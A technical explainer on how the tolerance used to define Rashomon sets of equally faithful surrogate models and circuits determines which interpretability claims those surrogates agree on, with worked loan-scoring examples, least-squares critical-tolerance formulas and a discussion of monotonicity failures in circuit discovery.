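# How the Faithfulness Tolerance Decides What Equally Faithful Surrogates Agree On

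## Surrogate models, faithfulness and the set of equally faithful surrogates

A surrogate model is a simple model that people study in place of a complicated one. In machine learning, the complicated model is usually a trained neural network, a function with numerical parameters (dozens in a toy model, billions in a large language model) adjusted during training to fit data. Researchers can inspect these parameters but learn very little from them about why the network gives one output and not another. So they build a smaller model that behaves like the network, such as a decision tree with a dozen branches, and study that instead.

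The smaller model is rarely unique. Two trees can match the network about equally well yet use different inputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of surrogates in engineering and science, warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting physical explanations of the same system. One cautious response is to gather all the surrogates that are about equally faithful and believe only what they agree on. The tolerance, usually written ε (epsilon), is how much less faithful a surrogate can be than the best one, or than a reference surrogate, and still be included.

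### The target network and its surrogates

The target network, f, is the trained network under study. A surrogate, g, is a simpler model, or a pruned part of f, that stands in for f to explain it. There are at least three kinds of surrogate.

The most familiar surrogate is a small model, such as a decision tree or a linear model, fitted to pairs of inputs and the network's outputs rather than to the labels the network was trained on. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) review several versions in *Interpretability and Explainability*. LIME fits a simple model to match the network near one chosen input, with a penalty for complexity. Symbolic metamodelling searches among short formulas for the one with the smallest squared difference from the network over the whole input space.

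A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task when researchers remove or replace the rest. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and formally defines a circuit as any subgraph with at least one path from an input node to an output node. Unlike a fitted tree, a circuit keeps the network's own weights, so people use circuits to make claims about where in the network a computation happens.

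The remaining kind replaces whole layers with more readable ones. *Circuit Tracing* does this for language models, replacing their multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs, a standard building block) with a "cross-layer transcoder", a component trained to approximate them. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses the transcoder's reconstructions throughout, from a local one, which adds the reconstruction error back in. A local replacement model preserves the original MLP outputs on the prompt being studied however poor the transcoder is, so a perfect match on that prompt is no evidence of a good surrogate.

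### Faithfulness is not accuracy

A faithfulness loss is a number for how far a surrogate's outputs depart from the network's on a stated set of inputs. Its general form is

L(g) = average of d(g(x), f(x)) over inputs x drawn from a distribution D,

where d measures the gap between two outputs. Lower is more faithful. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root-mean-square difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, over 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set radius. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues use the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. They also mention the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

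The formula for fidelity does not use the true labels. Unlike accuracy, which compares predictions with the right answers, fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the network, including its mistakes. A surrogate that corrects one of the network's errors therefore becomes less faithful.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured how closely a linear surrogate matched a network and how well it predicted the true values in a dataset of medical insurance costs. Both were scored with R², the share of variance that a model accounts for. On the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and a linear model trained directly on those costs scored 0.78. The linear surrogate, trained on the network's outputs, scored 0.92 against those outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs. Faithfulness to the network is therefore different from accuracy, but the gap of 0.11 between the two linear models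 looks oddly large. If all the scores came from the same data, that gap would equal the part of the network's own error that a linear correction could remove. The network's total error was only 0.13, which suggests that the network was undertrained or that the scores came from a small test sample. A gap this large should not be expected in general.

### From Breiman's observation to a formal set

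The idea of studying all the good models at once began with models that were about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where a class of functions contains many different descriptions with about the same minimum error. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four people witness an incident and tell very different stories about it. Choosing the best five-variable regression from 30 candidate variables means comparing about 140,000 equations, and Breiman noted that many of them generally come within 1.0% of the lowest error. His three example equations have no variable in common. Breiman also found this effect in neural networks when he trained a small one 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

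Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the observation into something one can prove theorems about. They fix a class of models, a loss and a reference model, and then take every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference. Write G for the class of permitted surrogates and r for the reference, and put the faithfulness loss where they had a prediction loss:

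R(ε) = { g in G : L(g) ≤ L(r) + ε }.

This is the Rashomon set. L is an average over the whole distribution, so an analyst with a finite sample can compute only an empirical version of the set. Fisher and colleagues connect the two sets with a confidence result that enlarges ε to allow for sampling error.

They prefer to fix the reference in advance because the best model in the class is unknown, and because the theory gets harder when the same sample picks the reference. Their example is a flowchart that a hospital's emergency room already uses to predict the severity of injuries. Using another model from the class as the reference, instead of the best one, can add models to the set but cannot remove any, because the best model has the lowest loss.

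Much of the literature uses "Rashomon set" differently, for a collection of trained networks that are about equally accurate on the labels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation then describes just one arbitrary member of the collection, and another training run could have produced a network that works differently. That problem concerns which network to explain, whereas in the set defined above the network is fixed and only the surrogates vary.

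### Which results carry over from accuracy to fidelity

Most of the mathematics still holds when f(x) replaces the label. Neither the definition nor the sampling bounds depend on where the outcome came from, though the bounds do require a bounded loss and independent draws. Fisher and colleagues' main application, to the COMPAS recidivism score, already fits models to another model's outputs. Sampling error is also easier to reduce, because labels are often expensive, whereas an analyst with access to the network and plenty of inputs can compute f(x) for as many of them as time allows.

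Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise in the outcomes causes the Rashomon effect. Noise raises the variance of the loss, so models generalise worse and the analyst moves to a simpler class, in which a larger fraction of models look about equally good. Rudin adds that the effect may be weaker where the input determines the outcome. A network's input normally does determine its output. A chatbot's sampled text varies from run to run, but the probabilities it is sampled from need not. So a theorem that derives a large Rashomon set from label noise gives no reason to expect many equally faithful surrogates for a given network.

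At least among circuits, many surrogates can be equally faithful, probably because the network contains redundancy. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. In one that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found many different circuits with zero error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be ε-faithful to the same task. There are so many subsets of edges that some produce nearly the same result, and if the network's decision has a margin to spare, the small difference does not change the answer. This existence theorem does not establish how common such circuits are.

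Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits that do the same job in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), however, reports that alternative groups of neurons that suffice for an answer are common when the model's confidence in that answer is low and less common when it is high.

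### Three ways to write the cut-off

The simplest cut-off is absolute and admits g if L(g) ≤ ε. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, call this the "anchored" version. The additive cut-off, used in the definition above, admits g if L(g) ≤ L(r) + ε, and many papers use the best model as r. The relative cut-off allows a percentage increase in loss. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, admit g if L(g) ≤ (1 + ε) L(g\*), where g\* is usually the best model in the class, and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also describes a relative tolerance around the best observed loss. Fisher and colleagues call their additive form "relative", meaning relative to the reference, but that word is better kept for percentages.

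The same ε can mean different things under the three. Suppose an analyst fits six small trees to a network that scores loan applications, and measures loss as the share of applications on which the tree and the network disagree. The analyst chose tree C beforehand as the reference. Tree A turns out to have the lowest loss, and ε is 0.03 throughout.

| Tree | Loss | Inputs the tree uses | Absolute (loss ≤ 0.030) | Additive (loss ≤ 0.054) | Relative (loss ≤ 0.0206) |
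|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0200 | income, age | in | in | in |
| B | 0.0205 | income, age, debt | in | in | in |
| C | 0.0240 | income, debt | in | in | out |
| D | 0.0290 | income, region | in | in | out |
| E | 0.0450 | age, debt | out | in | out |
| F | 0.0600 | region | out | out | out |

The relative cut-off admits two trees, which share the inputs income and age. The absolute cut-off admits four, which share only income. The additive cut-off admits five, and no input appears in all of them.

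For a single network and a single class of surrogates, the choice of form is only a matter of notation, because each form sets a ceiling on the loss. An additive ε of 0.006 or a relative ε of 0.5 would reproduce the absolute ceiling of 0.030. The forms give different results when the same ε is applied to another network. If the best tree for a second network has a loss of 0.05, no tree meets the absolute ceiling of 0.030. This is why Fisher and colleagues add the reference model to the set by hand when they discuss absolute cut-offs.

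When the best loss is zero, a relative cut-off admits only perfect surrogates, whether the tolerance is 1% or 500%. This is rare with noisy labels but normal with circuits, because the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself unless a size limit rules it out. If the whole network is the reference, L(r) is zero and the additive and absolute cut-offs are the same.

### What has to accompany the number

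A tolerance of 0.03 or 5% means nothing by itself. Dong and Rudin note that the Rashomon set depends implicitly on the loss function and the dataset. For surrogates, an analyst has to state the loss, the input distribution, the reference and the complexity budget, which is the limit on a surrogate's size.

The choice of loss affects which surrogates fall within a given tolerance, even when two losses rank surrogates identically. A surrogate within 10% of the best root-mean-square error is within 21% of the best mean squared error, because 1.1 squared is 1.21. The discrepancy can be larger between KL divergence and cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the target network. If that constant is 1.00 and the best surrogate has a divergence of 0.02, a 5% tolerance on the divergence allows values up to 0.021, but a 5% tolerance on the cross-entropy allows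 divergences up to 0.071. An additive tolerance would allow the same surrogates under both measures. With circuits, the loss also depends on how the researcher replaces the removed parts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and resampling their values led to completely opposed verdicts on the same neurons.

Measured fidelity depends on the input distribution. Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range in a California housing dataset and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity, measured as R² against the network's predictions, was about 0.65 within that range and 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth. A rule that admits surrogates with an R² of at least 0.5 would therefore accept or reject this one depending on which homes the analyst tested. On the highest-income tenth, fidelity was still about 0.65,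 but the network's accuracy fell and the surrogate predicted the true prices better than the network did.

Changing the reference shifts the ceiling directly. In the loan example, replacing tree C with tree A lowers the additive ceiling from 0.054 to 0.050. The complexity budget also matters. Without one, a tree with a separate leaf for every distinct input in the sample has zero loss and explains nothing. A looser budget lowers the best achievable loss, and with it any ceiling tied to the best. If the best 8-leaf tree has a loss of 0.020 and the best 16-leaf tree has a loss of 0.005, then an additive tolerance of 0.010 above the best excludes the best 8-leaf tree under the looser budget. Some methods, such as LIME, instead add a complexity penalty to the objective, so the tolerance covers size as well as error. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, an ε of 0.03 admits a surrogate with three extra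 leaves that do not reduce its loss.

### Invariants and the rule of agreement

Let φ be a statement that is either true or false of each surrogate g in G. Then φ is an invariant at tolerance ε if φ(g) is true for every g in the Rashomon set R(ε). In the loan example, "the tree uses income" is an invariant under the absolute cut-off but not under the additive one, which admits tree E, a tree that doesn't use income.

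Statements about amounts can be invariants too. Fisher and colleagues define a model's reliance on a variable as its loss after the variable is scrambled divided by its loss before, so a value of 1 means no reliance. They report the lowest and highest reliance in the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every well-performing model in the class relies on the variable.

Whether equally faithful surrogates agree on a statement depends largely on how the statement describes them. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable, so a statement about what the circuit computes holds for all of them, while "this edge belongs to the circuit" may be true of only some.

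The cautious rule is to believe only the invariants, the claims that hold for every surrogate in the set. If the faithfulness loss cannot separate two surrogates, a claim that holds for only one of them reflects the analyst's choice of surrogate. Inferring that an invariant also holds for the network requires the set to contain at least one surrogate that resembles the network in the respect at issue. Whatever is true of every surrogate is then true of that one, and so of the network. Fisher and colleagues make this assumption explicitly for variable reliance. They require the class to contain a well-performing model that relies on the variable to the same degree as the unknown model, but not the unknown model itself. The assumption may well be false for a five-leaf tree used as a surrogate for a large network, and a low faithfulness loss does not establish it.

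Checking every member is also difficult. Rudin notes that software can now list all the good sparse decision trees for a dataset, and Méloux and colleagues could enumerate circuits in their tiny networks, but nobody can enumerate the circuits in a large language model. A single circuit that the search missed may be enough to refute an apparent invariant.

Even with a complete list, the properties we can believe under the rule depend on ε, because a larger ε can admit more surrogates, and adding surrogates can remove shared properties but never create them. The definition does not set ε. Breiman's 1.0% was an illustration, and Fisher and colleagues' bounds do not determine a value. We still have to decide how much worse than the reference a surrogate can be before a counterexample drawn from it stops counting.

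## Why a wider tolerance can only remove shared properties

Raising the tolerance can remove invariants but cannot create them. The proof compares two tolerances, ε₁ < ε₂, with the reference r held fixed.

1. Any surrogate with L(g) ≤ L(r) + ε₁ also satisfies L(g) ≤ L(r) + ε₂, so R(ε₂) contains everything in R(ε₁).
2. A statement that is true of every surrogate in R(ε₂) is therefore true of every surrogate in R(ε₁).

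A wider tolerance leaves the invariants unchanged if every surrogate it adds satisfies them. The proof does not depend on the loss or the kind of surrogate, so it applies to both decision trees and circuits.

It also covers the case of an absolute ceiling that no surrogate meets. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial Order in Chaos* that the set is then empty. Every statement is therefore trivially an invariant, and so is its negation.

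A larger complexity budget has the same effect as a wider tolerance if the ceiling on the loss stays fixed. Every tree with at most 8 leaves also has at most 16, so with the ceiling at 0.030, the 16-leaf set contains the whole 8-leaf set. Moving to 16 leaves can therefore only remove invariants. A ceiling tied to the best surrogate, however, can drop as the budget grows, so the "anchored" set, which *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines by a fixed loss, is safer for comparing budgets.

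### Where the proof does not apply

The proof assumes a fixed reference. In the example of the six loan trees, using tree C as the reference with a tolerance of 0.022 gives a ceiling of 0.046. This admits tree E, so "the tree uses income" is not an invariant. If the analyst then switches to tree A as the reference and raises the tolerance to 0.024, the ceiling falls to 0.044, tree E is excluded, and "the tree uses income" is an invariant again.

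This can easily happen by accident when the reference is the best model found so far. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, the set for California house prices contains the 16 models whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best observed value, 0.200. That puts the ceiling at 0.230. If another round of training produced a model with an error of 0.180, the ceiling would fall to 0.207, and any counterexamples with errors between 0.207 and 0.230 would drop out of the set.

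The proof also assumes a complete set, and most analysts have only a sample. If they draw a fresh sample at each tolerance, the sample at a wider tolerance may miss a counterexample that appeared at a narrower one. Drawing one pool and filtering it by loss prevents this, because the filtered pools are nested. But the pool itself may lack some counterexamples, so a statement can seem to hold at tolerances where it fails.

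Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, give an example small enough to check completely. From 19 measurements on each of 40 winged aphids, the task is to pick four that preserve as much as possible of the structure in all 19, with the lost structure scored out of 100. Fourteen selection methods from earlier work chose subsets whose losses differed by as much as 7.65 points, and four of the 19 measurements appeared in none of those subsets. Checking all 3,876 possible subsets shows that every measurement appears in some subset within 1.66 points of the lowest loss. Treating the fourteen choices as the Rashomon set would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that good subsets leave those four measurements out. One subset only 0.59 points above the lowest loss shares no measurements with the best one, so once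 the tolerance reaches 0.59 points, no measurement belongs to every admitted subset.

An incomplete set can still be useful if we know the direction of its error. For random forests, which average many decision trees, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that averages at least m of them. They choose m so that even a pessimistic bound on the loss stays within the tolerance. A wider tolerance allows a smaller m, so these families are nested. Because the bound guarantees that every forest in a family is within the tolerance, any disagreement in the family also exists in the full set, but an agreement may not extend that far.

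Finally, the proof applies only to statements that are true of *all* members, not to statements true of most. As the ceiling rises past the loan trees in order of loss, from A to F, the share of admitted trees that use debt is 0%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and then 50%. An analyst who believed whatever most of the trees agreed on would accept "the tree uses debt" with three trees, drop it with four, accept it again with five and drop it with six. Averages over the set can also move in either direction.

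The usefulness of the set can rise and then fall as the tolerance widens. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) examines choosing a forecasting model from the set with a particular decision in mind. It finds that the benefit peaks at a middle tolerance, because a narrow set lacks models that suit the decision and a wide one includes poor models that make the selection worse.

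Laberge and colleagues give two arguments for requiring unanimity, although it may seem too strict because one surrogate in a thousand can overturn a claim. First, majorities can produce circular rankings. If three surrogates rank the inputs (income, age, debt), (age, debt, income) and (debt, income, age), then two of the three rank income above age, two rank age above debt, and two rank debt above income. Second, the surrogate that disagrees is a good model by the analyst's own standard. If it is less faithful than all the others, a slightly lower tolerance will exclude it, and if it isn't, there is no reason to ignore it.

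A small experiment of theirs supports this second argument. They trained five neural networks on data from a known formula in which two inputs play symmetrical roles. At the point they examined, four networks gave more importance to one of these inputs and the fifth gave more to the other. The fifth had the second-lowest error. A majority vote would have ranked one input above the other despite their symmetry, whereas the unanimity rule leaves them unranked.

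### The least-squares case

For linear surrogates with a squared loss, we can calculate exactly how far the members of the set can differ. Let the surrogate be g(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of inputs, with inputs and outputs shifted to have an average of zero. The loss is the average of (f(x) − w·x)². Let ŵ be the weights with the lowest loss, and move to w = ŵ + δ. Expanding the square gives

L(w) = L(ŵ) − 2 × average of (f(x) − ŵ·x)(δ·x) + average of (δ·x)².

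The middle term is zero. If the remaining error f(x) − ŵ·x were correlated with any input, changing the weight on that input would reduce the loss, and ŵ would not be the best. So

L(w) − L(ŵ) = δᵀΣδ,

where Σ is the matrix of average products of the inputs. For standardised inputs, which have a variance of 1, this is just their correlation matrix. With ε counted from the best surrogate, the Rashomon set contains all the weights for which δᵀΣδ ≤ ε. If no input is an exact combination of the others, this is an ellipsoid centred on ŵ.

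The right-hand side does not depend on the network f. Semenova and colleagues observe the same for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights and includes ordinary least squares as a special case. They call this unusual, because with other methods the size of the set generally depends on the targets too. For linear surrogates, two networks evaluated on the same inputs therefore have ellipsoids of the same size and shape, and only the centres depend on the networks. This holds even if a linear surrogate matches one network almost perfectly and the other badly.

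Now take any linear quantity a·w. The difference between two weights, for example, has a = (1, −1). Over the ellipsoid this quantity ranges across

a·ŵ ± √ε × s, with s = √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a).

Laberge and colleagues prove this by rescaling the ellipsoid into a sphere of radius 1, where the furthest point in any direction is one unit from the centre. They write the formula with an absolute tolerance, so the term under the square root is the tolerance minus the best loss. The factor s depends only on the question asked and how the inputs are correlated.

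Because of the square root, the range widens fastest when the tolerance is near zero. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.001 widens the range as much as raising it from 0.001 to 0.004.

Coker and colleagues show that when the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, the range of a single parameter over the Rashomon set is a profile likelihood confidence interval, and each tolerance corresponds to a confidence level. This correspondence depends on a model of the noise in the outcomes. A deterministic network has no such noise, so we can't convert a surrogate's tolerance into a confidence level in this way.

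### The critical tolerance

The critical tolerance of a statement is the tolerance at which it stops being true of every admitted surrogate. It equals the loss of the most faithful surrogate that violates the statement minus the loss of the reference. In the loan example, the most faithful tree that does not use income is tree E, with a loss of 0.045. The reference, tree C, has a loss of 0.024, so the critical tolerance of "the tree uses income" is 0.045 − 0.024 = 0.021.

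The least-squares formula gives it directly. Suppose the statement is that a·w is positive, and its value for the best surrogate is m, which is above zero. The range reaches zero when √ε × s = m, so

critical tolerance = m² / s².

A statement therefore holds up to a wider tolerance if it is true by a large margin in the best surrogate (large m) or if the quantity it describes is hard to change without affecting the outputs (small s).

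Suppose an analyst fits a linear surrogate to the loan network using two standardised inputs, income and savings, with a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are 0.6 for income and 0.3 for savings. If the correlation is ρ, s² is 1/(1 − ρ²) for a single weight, 2/(1 − ρ) for the difference between the weights and 2/(1 + ρ) for their sum. The claim that income has the larger weight is about the difference, so m is 0.3, s² is 20 and the critical tolerance is 0.3²/20 = 0.0045.

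We can check this by hand. The nearest surrogate that violates the claim gives income and savings a weight of 0.45 each. Compared with the best surrogate, it moves 0.15 of weight from income to savings, which changes each output by 0.15 × (savings − income). The difference between the two inputs has a variance of 0.2, so the average squared change is 0.15² × 0.2 = 0.0045.

| Claim | Critical tolerance, correlation 0.9 | Nearest counterexample (income, savings) | Critical tolerance, correlation 0 | Nearest counterexample (income, savings) |
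|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income has the larger weight | 0.0045 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Savings has a positive weight | 0.0171 | 0.87, 0 | 0.09 | 0.60, 0 |
| Income has a positive weight | 0.0684 | 0, 0.84 | 0.36 | 0, 0.30 |
| The weights have a positive sum | 0.7695 | 0.15, −0.15 | 0.405 | 0.15, −0.15 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the outputs of the best surrogate have a variance of 0.6² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.774. This is also the excess loss of a surrogate with both weights at zero, which gives every applicant the same score. Once the tolerance reaches 0.774, the set includes this surrogate, so no combination of the weights is positive for every surrogate in the set. The claim about the sum holds until the tolerance reaches 99.4% of that value, while the claim about which weight is larger holds only until it reaches 0.6%.

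The sum stays shared at much wider tolerances than the difference because income and savings are nearly interchangeable. Shifting weight from one to the other hardly affects the outputs, but raising or lowering both weights together changes the outputs a lot. The variance of income plus savings is 3.8, 19 times the variance of their difference. The sum also has a larger margin, 0.9 against 0.3, and squaring that ratio gives 9. Multiplying 9 by 19 gives 171, the ratio of the two critical tolerances.

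With uncorrelated inputs, the factor of 19 disappears and the factor of 9 remains. The best surrogate's variance is then 0.45, and the four claims fail at tolerances of 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% of that variance. All except the claim about the sum have higher critical tolerances than before, because a surrogate can no longer use savings in place of income.

Coarse claims hold at wider tolerances partly because of logic. If one statement implies another, any counterexample to the weaker statement also refutes the stronger one, so the weaker one has a critical tolerance at least as high. For example, "both weights are positive" implies "the weights have a positive sum". But a claim about a sum does not automatically hold at wider tolerances than a claim about one of its parts, because the critical tolerance depends on how much the outputs change when the quantity changes. If income and savings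 had a correlation of −0.9, the claim that the weights have a positive sum would fail at a tolerance of 0.0405, the claim that income has a positive weight at 0.0684, and the claim that income has the larger weight at 0.0855.

Similar differences occur in models with more than two weights. Coker and colleagues fitted a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary, and accepted every classifier whose loss was at most 5% above the lowest. All of them put a new point on the same side of the boundary, but its scaled distance from the boundary ranged from about 0.4 to 1.6.

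Laberge and colleagues imitated the COMPAS recidivism score with kernel ridge regression, a more flexible method whose Rashomon set is still an ellipsoid. They compared a 22-year-old Black defendant with a score of 6 and a 54-year-old white defendant with a score of 3. In the best surrogate, both race and age contributed to the higher score. Among surrogates within 2% of the lowest loss, race contributed negatively in some, but age contributed positively in all of them, and no feature mattered more than age. The critical tolerance is therefore below 2% for the claim about race and above 2% for the claim about age. I would not put much weight on either result as a finding about COMPAS, because the surrogates were typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale and used seven features, while COMPAS uses 137.

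The formula also helps explain a result that surprised them. They fitted splines (curves made of joined pieces) to house prices and expected the simplest ones to keep the most agreement as the tolerance grew, but those lost agreement fastest. They suspect this is because the simplest splines fit worst, so their set contains worse models at the same excess. If the excess is measured in squared error, a worse fit can't widen the range, which depends on the excess and the inputs but not on the best loss. However, they state their tolerance in dollars, and a fixed number of dollars is a larger excess in squared error when the starting error is larger. Going from 30,000 to 30,200 dollars adds about 12 million in squared error, and going from 40,000 to 40,200 adds about 16 million. So their explanation is possible, though the splines also differ in other ways. A simple spline can have a sharp corner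 at a joint, which a smoother one can't reproduce, so the larger classes don't contain the smaller ones and the argument about complexity budgets doesn't apply.

### Removing one component from a network

A circuit is faithful if its loss is within the tolerance. A natural statement to test is "component i belongs to every faithful circuit". This can be tested by removing only i from the whole network N and measuring the loss of what remains, N∖i.

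If N∖i is faithful, then i does not belong to every faithful circuit, because N∖i is itself a faithful circuit without i.

The converse is that if N∖i is unfaithful, then i belongs to every faithful circuit. This also requires that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Suppose N∖i is unfaithful but some faithful circuit C lacks i. Then we can build N∖i by adding components to C, so N∖i must be faithful by the condition, which is a contradiction.

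Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this condition monotonicity and prove the same equivalence for sets of components. If monotonicity holds at every tolerance and the whole network is the reference, the loss of N∖i is exactly the critical tolerance of "i belongs to every faithful circuit". Finding all of these values for a network with 1,000 components takes 1,000 removals, although the network has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate circuits. Without monotonicity, the loss of N∖i is only an upper limit on the critical tolerance, because a more faithful circuit without i may exist.

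The easy direction can fail under a complexity budget. If a circuit may have at most 50 components, N∖i is usually much too large to count as a counterexample, so i could belong to every faithful circuit of the permitted size. The converse still holds under monotonicity, because a component that belongs to every faithful circuit also belongs to those within the budget.

A component that passes the removal test may still contribute. Suppose two components do the same job and either is enough. Removing one changes nothing, so neither belongs to every faithful circuit, but every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly warns that when components are redundant, a compact circuit can leave no effect unexplained and still miss contributors. Under monotonicity, removing both components does at least as much damage as removing either one. The claim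 "at least one of these two is in every faithful circuit" therefore has a critical tolerance at least as high as the claim about either component alone, much as surrogates can still agree on the sum of two correlated weights at tolerances where they no longer agree on the individual weights.

Hadad and colleagues use such groups to find small circuits. They call a group a blocking set if no circuit can be faithful without at least one of its members. Under monotonicity, the smallest collection of components that includes a member of every blocking set is also a smallest faithful circuit. In their experiments on image networks, they listed blocking sets of up to three components, which gave a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, a simple search found a circuit that matched this bound.

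### When a larger circuit is less faithful

Monotonicity fails when components cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues construct a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden components. Two compute ReLU(x), which equals x here, and the third passes x through unchanged. The output is the first ReLU minus the second plus the third component, so it always equals x. Setting any one component to zero changes the output to 0 or 2x, so none can be removed on its own. Yet the third component alone reproduces the network, and adding only one of the ReLUs to it makes the output wrong again.

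The test is also misleading in another of their examples. A network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, combines six components by exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ exclusive-or x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. Component v₁ alone is a perfect circuit, and so are v₂ and v₄ together. These two circuits share no component, so no component belongs to every faithful circuit, even at a tolerance of zero. Yet removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network changes the output, which wrongly suggests that all five are indispensable.

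Hadad and colleagues use this network to separate four meanings of "minimal".

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement, for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is such that removing it breaks faithfulness | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks faithfulness | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v₂, v₄ |
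| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The difference matters because many methods for finding circuits start with the whole network and delete components one at a time as long as the rest stays faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this search ends in a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotone. Otherwise it can stop much too early, as it does in the ReLU network, where it deletes nothing.

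The condition also fails in language models. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a model learns from examples to give sums that are off by one. Its first circuit, a set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), had a faithfulness score of 78.4%. Adding six more heads raised the score to 89%, and adding a seventh lowered it to 82%. With a cut-off of 85%, the circuit with six added heads would be faithful, but the one with seven would not.

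*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a stronger case. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the whole model's margin, and a circuit of 189 heads had a larger margin than the whole model. The remaining heads reduce the margin on balance, so restoring them all brings it back down to the whole model's level.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that faithfulness on a single input rises and falls sharply as edges are added, because a poor circuit can match the network on one input by coincidence. Over a large population of inputs, faithfulness improves much more steadily. The removal test is therefore more reliable when faithfulness is averaged over many inputs. Averaging does not guarantee monotonicity, though, which fails in both of the cancelling networks above however many inputs we use.

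Hadad and colleagues give a condition that guarantees it. They require the circuit to stay close to the network for every input in a region, whatever values the removed components take from a range that covers at least that region. When a component is added to the circuit, its value is computed by the network instead of replaced. If that computed value was already among the possible replacements, the worst case cannot get worse.

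This argument relies on the strong assumption that components can jointly take any combination of the values they can take separately. Two duplicate components violate it because their values are always equal. Components in successive layers also violate it when the earlier layer determines the later one. An analyst could avoid this problem by testing combinations that the network never produces, but a circuit might then fail because of those combinations.

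Certification is also slow. On a network for small colour images, certifying circuits against a continuous range of replacement values took about 90 minutes on average, while an ordinary test with fixed replacements took a fraction of a second. For a large language model, the removal test can therefore disprove the claim that a component is in every faithful circuit, provided there is no size limit, but it cannot confirm that claim. If a component fails the test, one still has to search for faithful circuits that leave it out.

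## Agreement that comes from accident when the tolerance is too tight

At a tolerance of zero, the Rashomon set often contains only the best surrogate, in which case every property of that surrogate is an invariant. Some of these properties reflect the target network, but others result only from the sampled inputs, the random seed or the fitting method. Raising the tolerance slightly doesn't help if it only adds near copies of the best surrogate, because they share its accidental properties.

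Suppose a loan network gives equal weight to income and savings, so the best linear surrogate over all applications gives each a weight of 0.45. The two inputs are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. An analyst fits the surrogate to 500 applications, and its outputs typically differ from the network's by 0.3. If these differences are unrelated to the inputs, the gap between the two fitted weights has a standard deviation of about 0.06 across samples. One sample might give income a weight of 0.48 and savings 0.42, and another might give the reverse.

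With a tolerance of 0.0001, the gap between the weights can move by about 0.045 in either direction, according to the least-squares formula. Income therefore has the larger weight in every admitted surrogate on the first sample, and savings does on the second. Each claim is an invariant on its own sample, but both are false. The surrogate with equal weights has an excess loss of 0.00018 on either sample, so a tolerance of 0.0002 admits it and removes both claims. This tolerance is only about 0.2% of the best loss, but with 50 applications instead of 500, the analyst would need one about ten times as large. As before, claims about the sum of the weights are much safer.

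### Five networks fitted to a symmetric function

The toy study by Laberge and colleagues, in which one network out of five disagreed with the rest, contains a false invariant of this kind. They drew 1,000 points with four inputs and labelled them with the formula

y = −8 cos(x₁ − x₂) cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃ + noise.

Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the formula unchanged, and x₄ does not appear in it. They then trained five networks, each with three hidden layers. The root-mean-square test errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. The labels had a standard deviation of 4.91, so even the worst network explained about 98% of the variance.

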